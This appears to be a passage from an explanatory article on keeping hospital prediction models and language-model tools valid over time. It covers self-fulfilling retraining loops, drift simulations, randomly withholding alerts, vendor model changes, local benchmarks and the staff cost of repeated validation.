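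Retraining can also reinforce predictions that come true because they lead doctors to withhold treatment, the kind studied in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. A model puts the patient's chance of survival at 9%, and the hospital does not offer ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, to anyone below 10%. The patient dies, and the prediction looks correct. When developers retrain the model on such deaths, its estimates for similar patients fall further.

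Retraining can still be worthwhile despite these risks. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* tested a model that uses triage information to predict which emergency patients will need a bed. Over six years of data, the original model had a mean AUROC of 0.875, compared with 0.893 when retrained every six months and 0.892 when retrained every quarter. The gain was modest, and the more frequent schedule added nothing. Because this was a simulation, the predictions never influenced who was admitted. The result therefore supports retraining models whose output hardly affects the outcome, but provides little evidence about models whose alerts prompt treatment.

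The cleanest remedy is to withhold the alerts from some patients at random. Their outcomes show how well the model predicts when nobody acts on it, and provide safer data for retraining. Comparing them with the other patients also shows whether the alerts help, which ordinary monitoring cannot do. The hospital with 100 encounters a day would need more than three years to collect 369 cases among the held-out patients if it held out 10%, and about eight months if it held out half. Withholding alerts is easy to justify while nobody knows whether they help, but it becomes much harder once a trial has shown that they save lives.

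Where randomizing is unacceptable, analysts can use causal inference, a family of statistical methods, to estimate what would have happened to treated patients without the treatment. The estimate depends on the records showing why clinicians treated some patients and not others. If a nurse acted because a patient looked gray but didn't record that, the methods cannot correct for it.

### Language models that change after purchase

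Repeated testing is harder with language models, because the vendor may replace the underlying model without renaming the product. The hospital has then validated software it no longer uses. Richwine and colleagues found that 85% of hospitals with generative AI got at least some of it from third parties, while 29% had developed some themselves. The Joint Commission and CHAI advise hospitals to arrange for vendors to tell them about model changes that might require an unplanned check. A contract can also let the hospital delay an update until it has tested the new version.

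Hospitals can keep a few hundred local cases and rerun them on each new version of the tool. This is a small private benchmark, so it can show that the answers have changed but not that patients are better off. Someone also has to judge the new text, since two differently worded discharge summaries may be equally good. Reviewing samples of live output helps, but it can easily miss rare mistakes. If clinicians review 100 notes and find no dangerous errors, the true rate could still be as high as 3%.

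Hospitals cannot rely on users to report every problem. Yuksel (2025) describes a European university hospital that runs a language model on its own computers, so it controls when the model changes. The hospital piloted the assistant with 28 physicians, then released it to all staff, and 1,028 people used it over the next five months. Users gave less feedback than in the pilot, although more than half of the clinicians used the assistant at least weekly. Fewer complaints may mean only that people have stopped sending them, so Yuksel recommends automated monitoring as well.

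### Repeated testing and its cost

Advocates of repeated local validation argue that a hospital's own validation results can go out of date as its patients, equipment and treatments change. They say hospitals should revalidate a tool regularly and worry less about whether it once passed an external test.

The objection is that few hospitals have the resources to do this properly for every tool they use. According to Richwine and colleagues, hospitals with AI reported an average of 9.4 uses each in 2025. If a clinician needed 20 minutes to confirm each of 369 cases, one tool would take 123 hours and nine would take about 1,100, more than half of a full-time work year. That doesn't include time spent looking for cases the records missed. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a 2026 review, reports that most hospitals lack the infrastructure and trained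 staff for continuous oversight. A strict rule could therefore lead small hospitals to give up useful tools or run tests too small to be informative.

Hospitals can avoid much of this cost because not every tool needs the full test every year. Software that predicts missed appointments can do little harm if it drifts. For tools that guide treatment, hospitals can check inputs, alert rates and staff responses continuously, and repeat the full test after a new version, a new scanner or a change in how they treat the condition. But testing only after known changes can miss concept drift, which can occur without any visible change in the data. A hospital that relies on an alert for a deadly condition therefore still needs to compare predictions with outcomes at regular intervals, using other hospitals' data if it has too few cases of its own.
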